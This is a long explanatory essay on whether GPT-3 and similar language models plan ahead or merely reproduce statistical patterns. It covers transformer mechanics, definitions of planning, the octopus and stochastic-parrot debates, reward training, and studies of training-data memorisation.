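# Do language models such as GPT-3 anticipate where a text is heading, or only reproduce statistical patterns?

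## How GPT-3 is trained and how it continues a text

GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in May 2020, is a language model, a program that takes in text and gives a probability to each word or part of a word that could come next. Given the first lines of a news story, it can carry on for several paragraphs, grammatically and mostly on topic. Some people say that it must anticipate where a text is heading, since otherwise the sentences would not hang together. Others say that it only reproduces statistical patterns in the huge body of writing OpenAI trained it on. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) report that human judges had difficulty telling its news articles from articles by people, but that its longer samples lose coherence, contradict themselves and sometimes include non sequiturs.

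Part of the dispute goes away once it is clear what the model computes.

### From text to probabilities

GPT-3 processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. How a word is split depends more on how often the pieces occur than on grammar. For example, one common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, *Understanding Large Language Models*, 2026). GPT-3 uses the same tokenization as its predecessor, GPT-2, which has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (Radford, Wu and colleagues, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*).

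GPT-3 is a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) gives exact pseudocode for this design. GPT-3 first replaces each token with a list of 12,288 numbers and adds a second list that encodes the token's position in the text. The sum then goes through 96 layers, each of which updates it. The list for one token position at one layer is called a hidden state.

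Each layer starts with attention, which brings in information from other positions. From each hidden state, the layer computes three shorter lists, called a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the current position's query with the key of every position up to and including that one, turns the products into weights that add up to 1, and uses these to average the values. If "baseball" occurred earlier in a text, attention can shift the hidden state for "bat" towards the sport and away from the animal. A small feed-forward network then transforms each position's state separately. Both steps add their result to the existing hidden state, which is therefore a running total of the layers' contributions.

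GPT-3's attention covers only the current and earlier positions in a text, because a mask sets the weight of every later position to zero. If the model anticipates where a text is heading, it must therefore do so from the earlier text alone.

After the last layer, the model turns the final hidden state into 50,257 scores, one for each token in the vocabulary, and converts them into probabilities. One run of the network, from input text to these probabilities, is called a forward pass.

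The parameters, or weights, are the numbers in the matrices used in these multiplications. GPT-3 has 175 billion of them, nearly all in the attention and feed-forward matrices. These matrices hold about 12 × 12,288², or 1.8 billion, parameters per layer, which makes 174 billion across 96 layers. Every parameter in these layers is used to process every token, and none is an entry for a particular phrase.

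### The loss and its gradient

OpenAI set the parameters by next-token prediction. The model receives a passage of human text, gives probabilities for the token at each position from the tokens before it, and incurs a loss that depends on how much probability it gave to the token that really came next:

loss = − Σ log p(next token given the earlier ones)

The loss for a token is 0 if the model gave that token probability 1, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. As Radford and colleagues note, the probability of a whole text is the product of its next-token probabilities. The sum of the token losses is therefore minus the logarithm of the text's probability, so lowering the next-token loss on human texts is the same task as making those whole texts more probable.

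A small example shows how the correction works. Suppose only three words could come next, and the model gives them the scores 2, 1 and 0. To get probabilities, raise e to each score, which gives 7.389, 2.718 and 1, and divide each result by their total, 11.107. The probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If the first word is the one in the text, the loss is −log 0.665, or 0.41. (Had it been the third word, the loss would have been 2.41.)

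The gradient measures how the loss changes when each score changes slightly. The loss is the logarithm of the total above minus the score of the correct word, so its derivative with respect to any word's score is that word's probability, minus 1 if the word is the correct one. With the first word correct, the gradient is (−0.335, 0.245, 0.090). The loss falls when the first score goes up and the other two come down, and the second score should come down further than the third because its word was given more probability. Subtracting the gradient from the scores raises the first word's probability from 0.665 to 0.77 and lowers the loss to 0.26. If the third word had been correct, the gradient would have been (0.665, 0.245, −0.910), a much larger correction because the model had given that word a probability of only 0.090.

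Training changes the scores by adjusting the parameters that produce them. The training program uses calculus to carry the gradient back from the scores through all 96 layers and calculate, for each of the 175 billion parameters, how much the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly. It then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Brown and colleagues used a refined version of this rule called Adam, with about 3.2 million tokens per batch and 300 billion tokens in all, or roughly a hundred thousand updates.

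Later positions draw on earlier hidden states through attention, so the gradient of the loss at a later token also flows back into the computation at earlier positions. In principle, training can therefore favour hidden states that don't help predict the very next token but do help predict a later one. This is possible even though GPT-3 is trained only to predict the next token. Only experiments can show whether it happens.

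The loss also has no term for where a text should end up. It weights every token equally, which Brown and colleagues list as a limitation because some tokens matter far more than others.

### Does the model search its memory by trial and error?

A popular account of GPT-3 is roughly that the model remembers combinations of words and responds to a prompt by searching its parameters, by trial and error, for a combination that fits. Parts of this account come from reputable sources. Johnson and Iziev (2022) wrote in the New York Times, in *A.I. Is Mastering Language. Should We Trust What It Says?*, that neural networks learn through "endlessly repeated cycles of trial and error". Murati (2022), a senior OpenAI executive at the time, compares writing to filling in blanks in her Daedalus essay *Language & Coding Creativity*, adds that "these blanks are known as parameters", and credits GPT-3 with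 "a kind of reactive memory". The blog post *GPT-3 and me* quotes Cade Metz of the New York Times as saying that the model "identified more than 175 billion parameters" in the text.

"Trial and error" is only partly accurate as a description of training. Training does measure an error, the loss, and repeat the cycle many times. But a trial-and-error method would change a parameter, run the model again and keep the change if the loss went down, so trying each parameter once would take 175 billion runs. Gradient training calculates the corrections to all the parameters from one run forward and one calculation backward, as in the three-word example. Chance does affect the starting values and the order of the training text. Johnson and Iziev give a better account further on, where the right word starts out thousands of places down the list and the software strengthens the connections that led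 to it.

The remarks about parameters are wrong in a more basic way. The blank in Murati's comparison corresponds to the next token, not to a parameter. The 175 billion figure is the number of parameters, not of patterns that GPT-3 found in its training text. OpenAI's engineers fixed that number before training began, and training only set the parameters' values.

GPT-3's parameters don't change while it writes, and nothing searches through them. The model runs one forward pass, a separate routine picks a token according to the resulting probabilities, and the program adds that token to the text before the next pass. This happens "over and over", as Murati says, but the routine may not pick the likeliest token each time. A setting called temperature controls how it chooses. At a temperature of 1, the routine draws tokens at exactly the model's probabilities, so the first word of the example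 would come up about two times in three. As the temperature approaches 0, the chance of picking the likeliest token approaches 100%.

GPT-3's weights stay fixed even when it appears to learn something from its prompt. Brown and colleagues tested this ability by putting a task description or up to about a hundred worked examples before the question, with no gradient updates. The added text changes the model's hidden states, and all of the adaptation takes place there. Any plan the model might have would also be in its hidden states. Only the text and what the model can compute from it carry over from one token to the next. However, because the attention mask prevents each position from using later tokens, the hidden states at earlier positions are the same on every later pass. If one of them encodes something about a word still to come, that information remains available to attention until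 the model writes the word.

Murati traces the idea of remembered combinations to the Russian mathematician Andrey Markov, who in 1913 wrote out the first 20,000 letters of Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin* and measured how the preceding letters affect the chance of a vowel or a consonant. An n-gram model does the same with tokens. It counts how often each token followed the last few tokens in a body of text and turns the counts into probabilities. A five-gram model, for instance, looks up the last four tokens and gives each possible next token a probability proportional to how often it followed those four.

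Such a table quickly runs out of data. A vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows 50,257⁵, or about 3 × 10²³, sequences of five tokens. GPT-3's training covered 3 × 10¹¹ tokens, so it contained at most about one in a trillion of these sequences. Most of them are gibberish, and practical n-gram models use shorter sequences when a longer one has no count. But five tokens are only three or four words, and GPT-3 conditions on up to 2,048 tokens. Almost any paragraph a user types is new as a whole, so a table has no entry for it. GPT-3 has to compute its probabilities from regularities that carry over from one text to another. According to Keller and Eisenmann, neural networks overtook n-gram models around 2015 in tasks such as translation and text classification.

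### What "anticipating" can mean

In the weakest sense of the word, a model anticipates if it assigns probabilities to the next token. GPT-3 is built to do this, and nobody in the debate disputes it. N-gram models do it too, and Markov did it by hand for vowels and consonants.

In a stronger sense, a model anticipates if its hidden states hold information about text further ahead, such as the topic of the next paragraph or the word that will end the line. This concerns what someone could read out of the model, and it can be true for trivial reasons. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. An observer could use its states to predict many tokens ahead, even though the task requires no planning.

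Planning, the strongest sense of anticipation, is a claim about causes. Hanna and Ameisen give two conditions for it. In forward planning, the model represents a later word, and that representation causes the model to write the word. In backward planning, the representation also shapes the words in between, so that they lead up to the planned one. They call it latent planning when a model meets both conditions in its hidden states, without writing the plan out.

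Two of their examples show the difference between forward and backward planning. After "The capital of Texas", a model may already hold a representation of Austin. If removing it stops the model from writing "Austin" two tokens later, that is forward planning. It is not backward planning, because the word in between, "is", would have followed anyway. In the second example, "Someone who handles financial records is", the next word should be "an" if the model is going to write "accountant" and "a" if it is going to write "bookkeeper". A model that writes "an" because it already represents "accountant" is planning backward, since it has fitted an earlier word to a later one.

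Definitions of planning differ. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) defines it using features, which are directions in a model's internal activity that respond to one recognisable concept. A feature must point to a particular future token, and subtracting the feature at an earlier position must affect that token. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) defines latent planning more loosely, as internal representations of future outputs that causally shape what the model writes. All three definitions require a causal effect, but only Hanna and Ameisen separately require that the model fit the words in between to the planned word. The Texas case could count as planning under a looser definition but would fail theirs. Some disagreements about whether a model "plans" are about which definition to use, and experiments can't settle those.

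### What "statistical pattern" can mean

The phrase "reproducing patterns" is also ambiguous. Sometimes it means memorisation, or writing out a stretch of the training text word for word. GPT-3 had some opportunity to do this. Brown and colleagues report that training covered its Wikipedia text about 3.4 times, but less than half of the much larger collection of filtered web pages. They also compared the model's loss on training text with its loss on held-out text, and found a gap that barely grew with model size. A model that mainly stored passages should do far better on those passages than on new text. But the comparison is an average, so GPT-3 could still copy a good deal in particular places.

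"Reproducing statistical patterns" sometimes means relying on short-range word counts, as an n-gram model or its equivalent does. In the LAMBADA test, a model must supply the last word of a passage, and the passages are chosen so that a person needs at least 50 tokens of context to get it. GPT-3 supplied the right word 76% of the time with no examples in its prompt and 86% with examples. Part of the test had leaked into the training data, but on the passages that Brown and colleagues could confirm had no overlap, the score was within half a percentage point of the full result. A model that tracks only the last few tokens would be unlikely to score this well. The results are therefore evidence that GPT-3 uses distant earlier text, but they provide little evidence about whether it represents text still to come.

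In the widest sense, a statistical pattern is any regularity that a system has learned from text, such as grammar or the tendency of stories to resolve what they set up. Everything GPT-3 does is statistical in this sense, because training on text set all of its parameters, so calling its behavior statistical doesn't rule anything out. In rhymed couplets, for example, the second line ends on a rhyme, and the words before the rhyme lead up to it. A network might learn to reproduce both regularities by representing the rhyme word early and choosing the rest of the line to fit. It would then be reproducing a statistical pattern by planning.

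The two sides of the question contradict each other only if "pattern" is meant narrowly, as in "GPT-3 copies passages" or "GPT-3 counts short word sequences". Those claims could turn out false, and to the extent that they are true, they leave little for planning to explain. The broader claim that GPT-3 learned everything from the statistics of text is true, but it is compatible with any answer about anticipation. The label "stochastic parrot" is persuasive partly because it blurs the narrow claims with the broad one. Keller and Eisenmann describe the current dispute in similar terms. In their account, critics infer from the simplicity of the training task that memorised patterns explain the behaviour, which they argue misunderstands what optimisation on a simple task can produce.

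### Looking inside, and at which models

Output alone rarely separates these possibilities, since a well-formed couplet might come from planning, copying or luck. Researchers therefore examine hidden states, mainly with probes and interventions. A probe is a small classifier that they train to predict some property from the hidden states, such as the topic of a sentence the model has not yet written. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it to produce the output, which is why good studies add controls. In an intervention, the researcher changes a hidden state while the model runs and checks whether the output changes. The researcher can add a chosen direction to the state (steering) or replace it with a state from a run on another input (activation patching). Probes can test whether information about later text is present, but testing the causal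 claims in forward and backward planning requires interventions.

Outsiders can use neither tool on GPT-3, because OpenAI never released the weights and offered access only through an interface that takes in text and returns text. Nearly all the internal evidence comes from other models, such as the Qwen-3 family that Hanna and Ameisen study, whose weights anyone can download. These models are also transformers trained to predict the next token, so findings about them make similar mechanisms in GPT-3 more plausible. How much more plausible is a matter of judgement and depends on the models' size and training.

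The original GPT-3 was a base model, trained only to predict the next token. Current models also go through post-training, and Keller and Eisenmann list its main forms as tuning on instructions, tuning on human ratings of the model's answers, and training to write out intermediate reasoning before an answer. A rating applies to a whole answer, so it can reward an early word for what it leads to, and a model that writes out its reasoning can put a plan into plain text, where it is no longer latent. Signs of planning in such a model may therefore come partly from post-training. Hanna and Ameisen used instruction-tuned Qwen-3 models in their main experiments and ran further experiments on base models, which are more comparable to GPT-3.

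## Arguments from the training objective

Many people on both sides of the dispute believe they can answer the question from the training task alone, without examining a model's internals. One side argues that a system trained only on text can learn nothing but patterns in text. The other replies that no system could predict text well without working out what the text is about. Both arguments predate most of the experiments and still shape how people interpret them.

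### The octopus

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) argue that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. The paper came out in July 2020, a few weeks after GPT-3, but takes its examples from two earlier models, GPT-2 and BERT.

In this argument, form is anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. Meaning is a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that e can evoke. Understanding an expression means recovering i from e. A dialogue in Bender's 2026 lecture *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"* shows why this takes more than the words. One person wonders aloud whether to take an umbrella and asks if it's raining, and the other answers "Yes". The first person has to guess whether the answer was meant as a recommendation to take the umbrella.

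In the thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and chat over an undersea telegraph cable. An octopus taps the cable. It is extremely intelligent and good at statistics, but it knows no English and can't see the islands. After listening for a long time, it can predict very accurately how B will answer A. Then it cuts the cable and answers in B's place.

The octopus handles small talk well. A then sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how B got on with it. The octopus has never seen rope or a coconut, so it answers as B used to answer similar messages, with "Cool idea, great job!" A may accept this, but only because A supplies the meaning. Finally, a bear attacks, and A, holding a couple of sticks, begs for help making a weapon. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus fails here because it can't connect words to things. GPT-2 produced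 "You're not going to get away with this!" when they gave it the bear question.

Bender and Koller's octopus can already predict B's replies before anyone mentions a catapult, so their argument that it lacks understanding doesn't rule out anticipation. They do predict that its language will eventually diverge from that of someone who knows what the words stand for.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, recommends that students work through the natural counter-arguments to the octopus argument. An obvious one is that GPT-3 was trained on far more than two people's chat, including plenty of text about bears and sticks. Bender and Koller answer that the amount of text is irrelevant because people always have new things to say, so an octopus without meaning would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. But GPT-3 relies on regularities that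 carry over between texts, so even without understanding it wouldn't have to memorise every pair. How far those regularities extend is an empirical question.

Bender and Koller also imagine a model trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, with no compiler and no separate record of what any program does. They expect it to fail if asked to run a program, since the code doesn't show what running it would do. Colleagues objected that the code includes unit tests, which specify what a function should return for a given input. Bender and Koller grant this, but say that the developers would have to equip the model to recognise and interpret such tests.

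Next-token training can favor models that learn what words mean, even though the training data contains only the form of language. In a line of code that checks whether add(3, 5) equals 8, the 8 is one of the tokens to predict, and a model that has learned what "add" does will have a lower loss there than one that hasn't. Ordinary text has many similar places, such as worked sums and questions followed by answers, where what comes next depends on what the earlier words mean.

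One of the paper's predictions failed almost at once. Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the words "Three plus five equals" and, according to a comment on the essay *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, judged the task beyond "any pure LM". GPT-3, a pure language model, got every two-digit addition in OpenAI's test right when given examples in its prompt. Other successes would not count against the paper's argument. Bender and Koller say that if models trained on unpaired texts in two languages came to translate as well as systems trained on translations, it would follow that accurate translation doesn't require understanding.

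### The stochastic parrot

Bender, Gebru and colleagues coined the phrase "stochastic parrot" in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). They describe a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, according to probabilities about how they combine and "without any reference to meaning". They argue that the resulting text can't be grounded in an intention to communicate, a model of the world or a model of the reader's state of mind, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener.

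Salvaggio (2026), a sympathetic reader, goes through the passage line by line in *🎯🦜* and questions parts of it. He notes that much of the training text is people sharing thoughts with a listener, although the data keeps only the surface of that. He finds the passage's denial about the reader hardest to accept, because an industry calibrates these systems to an imagined reader.

Whether a text has an intention behind it depends partly on what counts as an intention, but it is a factual question whether a network's hidden states contain a model of the world. The contents of the training data can't settle that question. Astronomers work out a distant star's temperature from its light alone, and a network trained only on text could likewise form a model of the world the text describes.

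The phrase about stitching sequences together sounds like a description of an n-gram model. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* argues that this version of the claim is refuted because large language models are not Markov chains, systems in which the next step depends only on the current state. A commenter objects that the 2021 paper describes big steps from n-gram models to transformers, so its authors knew the difference. In any case, whether GPT-3 is a Markov chain doesn't determine whether it can plan. Strictly speaking, it is one, because it takes in a limited stretch of text, which can be treated as the current state. Its internal activations could still encode a plan.

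In 2026 Emily Bender and Margaret Mitchell, who coauthored the "stochastic parrots" paper, said that people had stretched the phrase. According to Ainauten's *Emily Bender Sets the Record Straight on "Stochastic Parrots"*, Bender told IEEE Spectrum that she meant it only for large language models that generate text, not for all AI, and that it wasn't an insult. The paper also covered environmental impact, bias and poor data collection, which the meme left out. Mitchell likewise excludes "AI systems" in a post called *No, "AI" is not a Stochastic Parrot*, which is quoted at length in comments on *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*. She writes that language models "are not designed for verbatim playback of text" but "parrot smaller spans" according to how probable they are as continuations.

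If the spans are single tokens, the description fits any text that GPT-3's vocabulary can spell. If they are several words long, researchers can test the claim against the training text.

Bender's central position hasn't changed. In the encyclopedia entry *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) describes the models behind current chatbots as "only manipulating linguistic form". In her view, readers supply the meaning, because making sense of language means imagining a mind behind it. As an alternative to the claim that models reason, she proposes that the system models the distribution of word forms and the people testing it interpret this as reasoning. She also objects that claims about capabilities extrapolate from benchmarks without a theory of how the system produces its answers. It is fair to ask for such a theory, and studying mechanisms is the way to develop one. But her alternative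 doesn't really compete with the claim that models reason, because "modelling the distribution of word forms" describes the task, and some form of reasoning might be one way of doing it.

Bender made a stronger claim in *Don't Try to Get Answers from a Stochastic Parrot*, a November 2024 talk reported in The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'*. She said that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared asking a model to asking a Magic 8 ball. Taken literally, the claim about chance is false, because a random draw from GPT-3's vocabulary would almost never supply the last word of a LAMBADA passage, which GPT-3 usually got right. A milder version would be true, that nothing in the loss favours a true sentence over a false one that people write more often.

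*Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* distinguishes seven claims that people make with the phrase "stochastic parrot". The last column here shows what kind of evidence is relevant to each claim.

| Claim | What it denies | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Markovian | that the model does more than track which tokens follow which | tests on new text, studies of hidden states |
| Unreasoning | that its internal steps amount to reasoning | interventions, once the critic says which steps are required |
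| Optimisation artefact | that its skill will survive unfamiliar input | tests on unfamiliar input |
| Frozen knowledge | that a model with fixed weights can revise a belief | tests of learning from the prompt, plus a definition of "belief" |
| Social normative | that it can answer for what it asserts | a decision by society |
| Teleological | that it pursues goals | experiments, plus a definition of "goal" |
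| Spiritual | that anything it does could count as the real thing | nothing |

The question of whether models anticipate where a text is heading falls under the claims that they are Markovian and unreasoning, which are about mechanisms. The essay objects that critics who lose on one claim can move to another. Defenders do something similar when they find a useful internal representation and declare that the model understands.

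### The detective novel

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave the best-known reply in a 2023 conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia. He described a detective novel with a complicated plot and many characters, in which the detective is about to name the murderer on the last page. Sutskever argues that a model must have followed the story to predict that name well. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, similarly argues that predicting the next word very well requires understanding the sentences before it, so the fact that a system predicts words is no reason to call it unintelligent.

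Part of this is provable. Let q be the probabilities with which human text continues after a given passage, and p the model's probabilities. Then

average loss = H(q) + KL(q ‖ p)

H(q), the entropy, is the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove. KL(q ‖ p) measures the mismatch between the model and the text, and it is zero only when p equals q. A model with the lowest possible loss would therefore give different probabilities after any two passages that people would continue differently. For example, if changing one clue in chapter three of a detective novel changes who the murderer is, the model's probabilities on the last page must change too.

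GPT-3 is a long way from that predictor. It takes in about 1,500 words at a time, so by the end of a novel nearly all the clues are out of its reach. With a longer window, the incentive to solve the crime would still be modest. Suppose there are four suspects. A model that hasn't followed the plot gives each name a probability of 0.25, for a loss of 1.39. A model that gives the right name 0.9 has a loss of 0.11. That is a big saving on one token, but over a novel of 100,000 tokens it comes to about 0.00001 per token. (Following the plot helps with other tokens too, so the full incentive is larger.)

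A model could also get the name in simpler ways. It may be the name that appears most often in the final chapter, or the training text may include a review that gives away the ending. Bender and Koller cite two studies in which BERT relied on similar shortcuts. Niven and Kao found that BERT's high score on a test of argument comprehension fell to chance when they added negated versions of the items, so that certain words no longer hinted at the answer. McCoy and colleagues found that BERT relied on word overlap when judging whether one sentence follows from another. It did much worse than chance on sentences they had built to make this shortcut fail.

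The training objective rewards any internal model that improves prediction, but researchers can't tell from the objective alone whether a particular network has learned such a model, or how far the model extends. They have to examine the network's internals, as they did with Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained on Othello moves.

The example is also more about comprehension than anticipation. The name is due on the last page, and a model could work it out there from the earlier text without having represented it one page before. An early guess would have to pay for itself on the words in between. It can, because authors know their endings and write towards them. If k stands for the culprit, then

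p(next word | text) = Σ p(k | text) × p(next word | text, k)

where the sum runs over the suspects. Say that authors who have made the butler guilty mention a missing key at this point 10% of the time, and other authors 1% of the time. A reader who is 80% sure of the butler should give the key a probability of 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.01, or 0.082. A reader who still treats the four suspects as equally likely should give it 0.0325. If the key does appear, the first reader's loss is 2.50 and the second's is 3.43.

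A good guess about the ending can improve next-token prediction long before the ending arrives. But the equation holds however a network computes the probabilities. GPT-3 might keep updating a guess about k, or it might have learned directly that keys appear after certain kinds of scene. Some researchers argue that next-token training even discourages preparation for later words, a claim that training experiments can test.

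### Reference, belief and redescription

Even if an experiment found a running guess about the butler inside a model, it would not settle whether the model's word "butler" refers to butlers. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen address this question in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* using externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends on its history in a community of speakers and not only on what is in the speaker's head. The philosopher Hilary Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because his use of it was connected to that of people who could. The words in a model's training text have a history of this kind, and Mandelkern and Linzen argue that this may be enough for the model's words to refer.

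On this view, the octopus could refer to coconuts without being able to pick one out. Bender and Koller tie meaning to communicative intent, so they could accept every fact in the argument and still deny that the octopus understands. Measuring a network's hidden states cannot settle whether its words refer to things, because the history of a word lies outside the network. Settling that question would also not show whether the model represents later words before it writes them.

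The computer scientist Murray Shanahan points out that someone who asks a language model who first walked on the Moon is really asking how a text beginning "The first person to walk on the Moon was" is likely to continue. He advises caution with words like "believes", which ordinarily apply to something that can check its beliefs against the world. He finds the word more fitting when a model is part of a larger system with tools or other contact with its surroundings. His advice is about vocabulary and doesn't settle what happens inside the model.

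Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, use the Moon example to make a bolder claim, that language models only appear to perform abduction. Abduction is the kind of inference that concludes from a wet lawn that it rained last night. They accept that models often choose the better of two explanations at close to human level, but argue that the models pick up the appearance of abduction from human texts full of explanations and are "stochastic" at their core. They remark that a model trained solely on astrology would give astrologically plausible answers.

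The astrology example shows that training a model to predict text rewards it for matching that text, whether or not the text is true. It doesn't show that the model infers nothing, because people who reason carefully from astrological premises also reach astrological conclusions. Floridi and colleagues also say that the process makes no reference to an external world model and that data correlations alone drive it. Correlations explain where the parameters came from, but that doesn't settle whether the parameters now implement something like a comparison of explanations, and they acknowledge an ongoing debate about implicit world models.

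In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, a survey of the debate, Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner call this kind of step the redescription fallacy: concluding that a system can't have some capacity because a lower-level description of the system doesn't mention it. By the same reasoning, a piano couldn't produce harmony because it is only hammers striking strings. "It only predicts the next token" works as an objection only with evidence that a next-token predictor can't have the capacity in question. It would also be a mistake to treat the fact that a network could implement planning as evidence that GPT-3 does. Millière and Buckner call for more work on internal mechanisms, which helps to guard against this second mistake.

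Restating a claim without the contested word is a simple way to tell a verbal dispute from a factual one. Bender and Inie (2026), in *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, recommend describing these systems by what people build and use them to do, without metaphors about cognition. "The model plans its rhyme" could become "a hidden state at the start of the line raises the probability of the rhyme word, and removing it changes the line", which keeps everything testable in the original claim. "The model truly understands the poem" cannot be restated this way until somebody says what would count as true understanding.

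### Training on rewards

The arguments so far concern models fitted to human text, such as the original GPT-3. In *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, Kempt and Lavie (2026) think the parrot metaphor suited those models but no longer suits models trained to reason. Such training often begins with more imitation, this time of step-by-step solutions written by people. People then rank the model's solutions, a second network learns to predict the rankings, and developers adjust the model to score well with that network. In mathematics and programming, a program can check the solutions instead, a method called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards.

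The objective is then no longer to match human text. In the simplest version of the method, the model writes an answer, the answer receives a reward R, and the parameters move in the direction that increases

R × Σ log p(token given the earlier ones)

where the sum runs over the tokens the model itself wrote. With R = 1, the update is the same as if a person had written that answer and the model were learning to predict it. With R = −1, it makes the same tokens less likely. Every token shares the same R, which is how this training can favour an early word for what it leads to.

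Training on human ratings or on rewards from running code removes a premise of the octopus argument. Bender and Koller define a language model as a system trained only to predict strings, and they say their argument doesn't apply when the training data includes information beyond form. Rewards from running code give a model some information about what programs do, which their Java learner lacked, and ratings give it information about readers. Bender discusses ratings as hidden, undervalued human labour, which they often are, but they also affect what the model can learn.

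Without the premise, the argument from form no longer rules out understanding in these models, but that is not evidence that they have it. Rewarding correct answers, like minimising loss, favours any process that produces them, including shortcuts. Much of the improvement that Kempt and Lavie describe comes from writing out intermediate steps, not from latent planning. The model then conditions on those steps, and Kempt and Lavie cite a theoretical result that this lets transformers solve problems they can't solve in a single step. They still expect the reasoning to be brittle, because the models lack grounding and common sense.

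The original GPT-3 had no reward training. If a newer model prepares its rhymes in advance, comparing it with its base version is the most direct way to find out whether predicting human verse was enough to teach it to do this.

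## Comparing model output with the training text

If a language model only combines sequences from its training data, researchers should be able to find those sequences there. Some studies search the training text for passages that a model has written. Others count which tokens follow which in that text and check how often predictions based on those counts match the model's next token. Most of this work is on GPT-2 and on models with public training data, because OpenAI has not released GPT-3's.

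### Copied passages

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, looked for copied training text in the output of the largest GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters. They generated 600,000 samples of 256 tokens each, some from an empty prompt and some from a few words of web text. Selecting the samples with the highest probability didn't work well, because many just repeated a phrase such as "I love you". It worked better to select samples whose probability under GPT-2 was much higher than another measure would suggest. One such measure was how much zlib, a compression program, could shrink the text. Repetitive text shrinks a lot, so a sample that hardly shrinks but has a high probability under GPT-2 may well be a copy.

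They selected 1,800 samples this way, searched the web for them and had OpenAI check the training data. Of these, 604 contained memorised text, such as news stories, error logs, software licences and people's contact details. They also got GPT-2 to write out a whole 1,450-line file from one snippet of code. The 604 samples are 0.1% of everything they generated, but the true share could be higher because they checked only 1,800.

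A few samples closely fit the "stitching" description. In one, GPT-2 described a real murder from 2013 but attributed it to someone who had died in a nightclub shooting in 2016. The murder and the person both appeared in the training data, but in unrelated documents.

Repetition made copying much more likely. One training document contained a list of Reddit links, some repeated many times. The largest GPT-2 could reproduce every link that appeared at least 33 times, while the smallest, given the same prompt, reproduced none. Carlini and colleagues also found at least one memorised passage among 1,000 GPT-3 samples that OpenAI had published.

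Starting from the training text is a better way to measure how much a model has memorised. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) gave models the beginning of a training passage, always selected the most likely next token, and checked whether the output exactly matched the next 50 tokens of the passage, or about 25 words. They mainly studied the GPT-Neo family, whose training text, the Pile, is public. The largest model in the family, GPT-J, has 6 billion parameters.

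The main sample deliberately included many passages that occur often in the Pile, so it supports comparisons but not an estimate of the overall rate of exact continuation. In this sample, a tenfold increase in model size raised the share of exact continuations by 19 percentage points. The share also rose with the number of times a passage was repeated in the Pile and with the length of the prompt. GPT-J completed 33% of the passages exactly after 50 tokens of context and 65% after 450.

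Carlini and colleagues tested whether larger models were simply better at guessing by giving the same prompts to GPT-2, which had a different training set. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, mostly number sequences, repeated tokens or common phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%. So most of GPT-Neo's exact continuations were memorised. In a random sample of 1,000-token passages from the Pile, GPT-J completed the last 50 tokens 7% of the time and GPT-2 did so 2% of the time. Carlini and colleagues conclude that GPT-J has memorised at least 1% of the Pile.

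The trend doesn't carry over between model families, so it can't simply be extended to GPT-3, which is about thirty times the size of GPT-J. The OPT models, which have up to 175 billion parameters, were trained on deduplicated text that partly overlaps the Pile. The 66-billion-parameter OPT model memorised a smaller share of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo, which has 125 million parameters. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) likewise found that a more capable model does not necessarily memorise at a higher rate.

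*Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models* (2023) points out that GPT-3 processed each passage in its training collection less than once on average. The models that Carlini and colleagues tested rarely memorised text that occurred only once. GPT-3 therefore probably copies mainly text that was repeated across the web, such as licences and famous quotations, but nobody outside OpenAI can measure this.

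### When a match counts as copying

A short match with the training text may be a coincidence. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) tested the base version of OLMo 2 32B, a model newer than GPT-3 with public training data, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training text and 5,000 from articles dated after its training data ended. After a 50-token prompt, the model wrote the next 50 tokens exactly for 0.74% of the training passages and about 0.04% of the later ones. For the next ten tokens alone, the rates were 7.54% and 1.84%, so the model matched unseen passages about a quarter as often as training passages.

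Cooper and colleagues also ran a test that detects weaker memorisation of books. They paired each of four books in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B with a later book by the same author that the model could not have seen. They counted a 50-token stretch of the older book as memorised if the model gave it a higher probability than any stretch of the newer one, leaving out quotations from older works. By this standard, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* and 53.3% of *The Hunger Games*, but almost nothing of the novel *Killer Instinct*.

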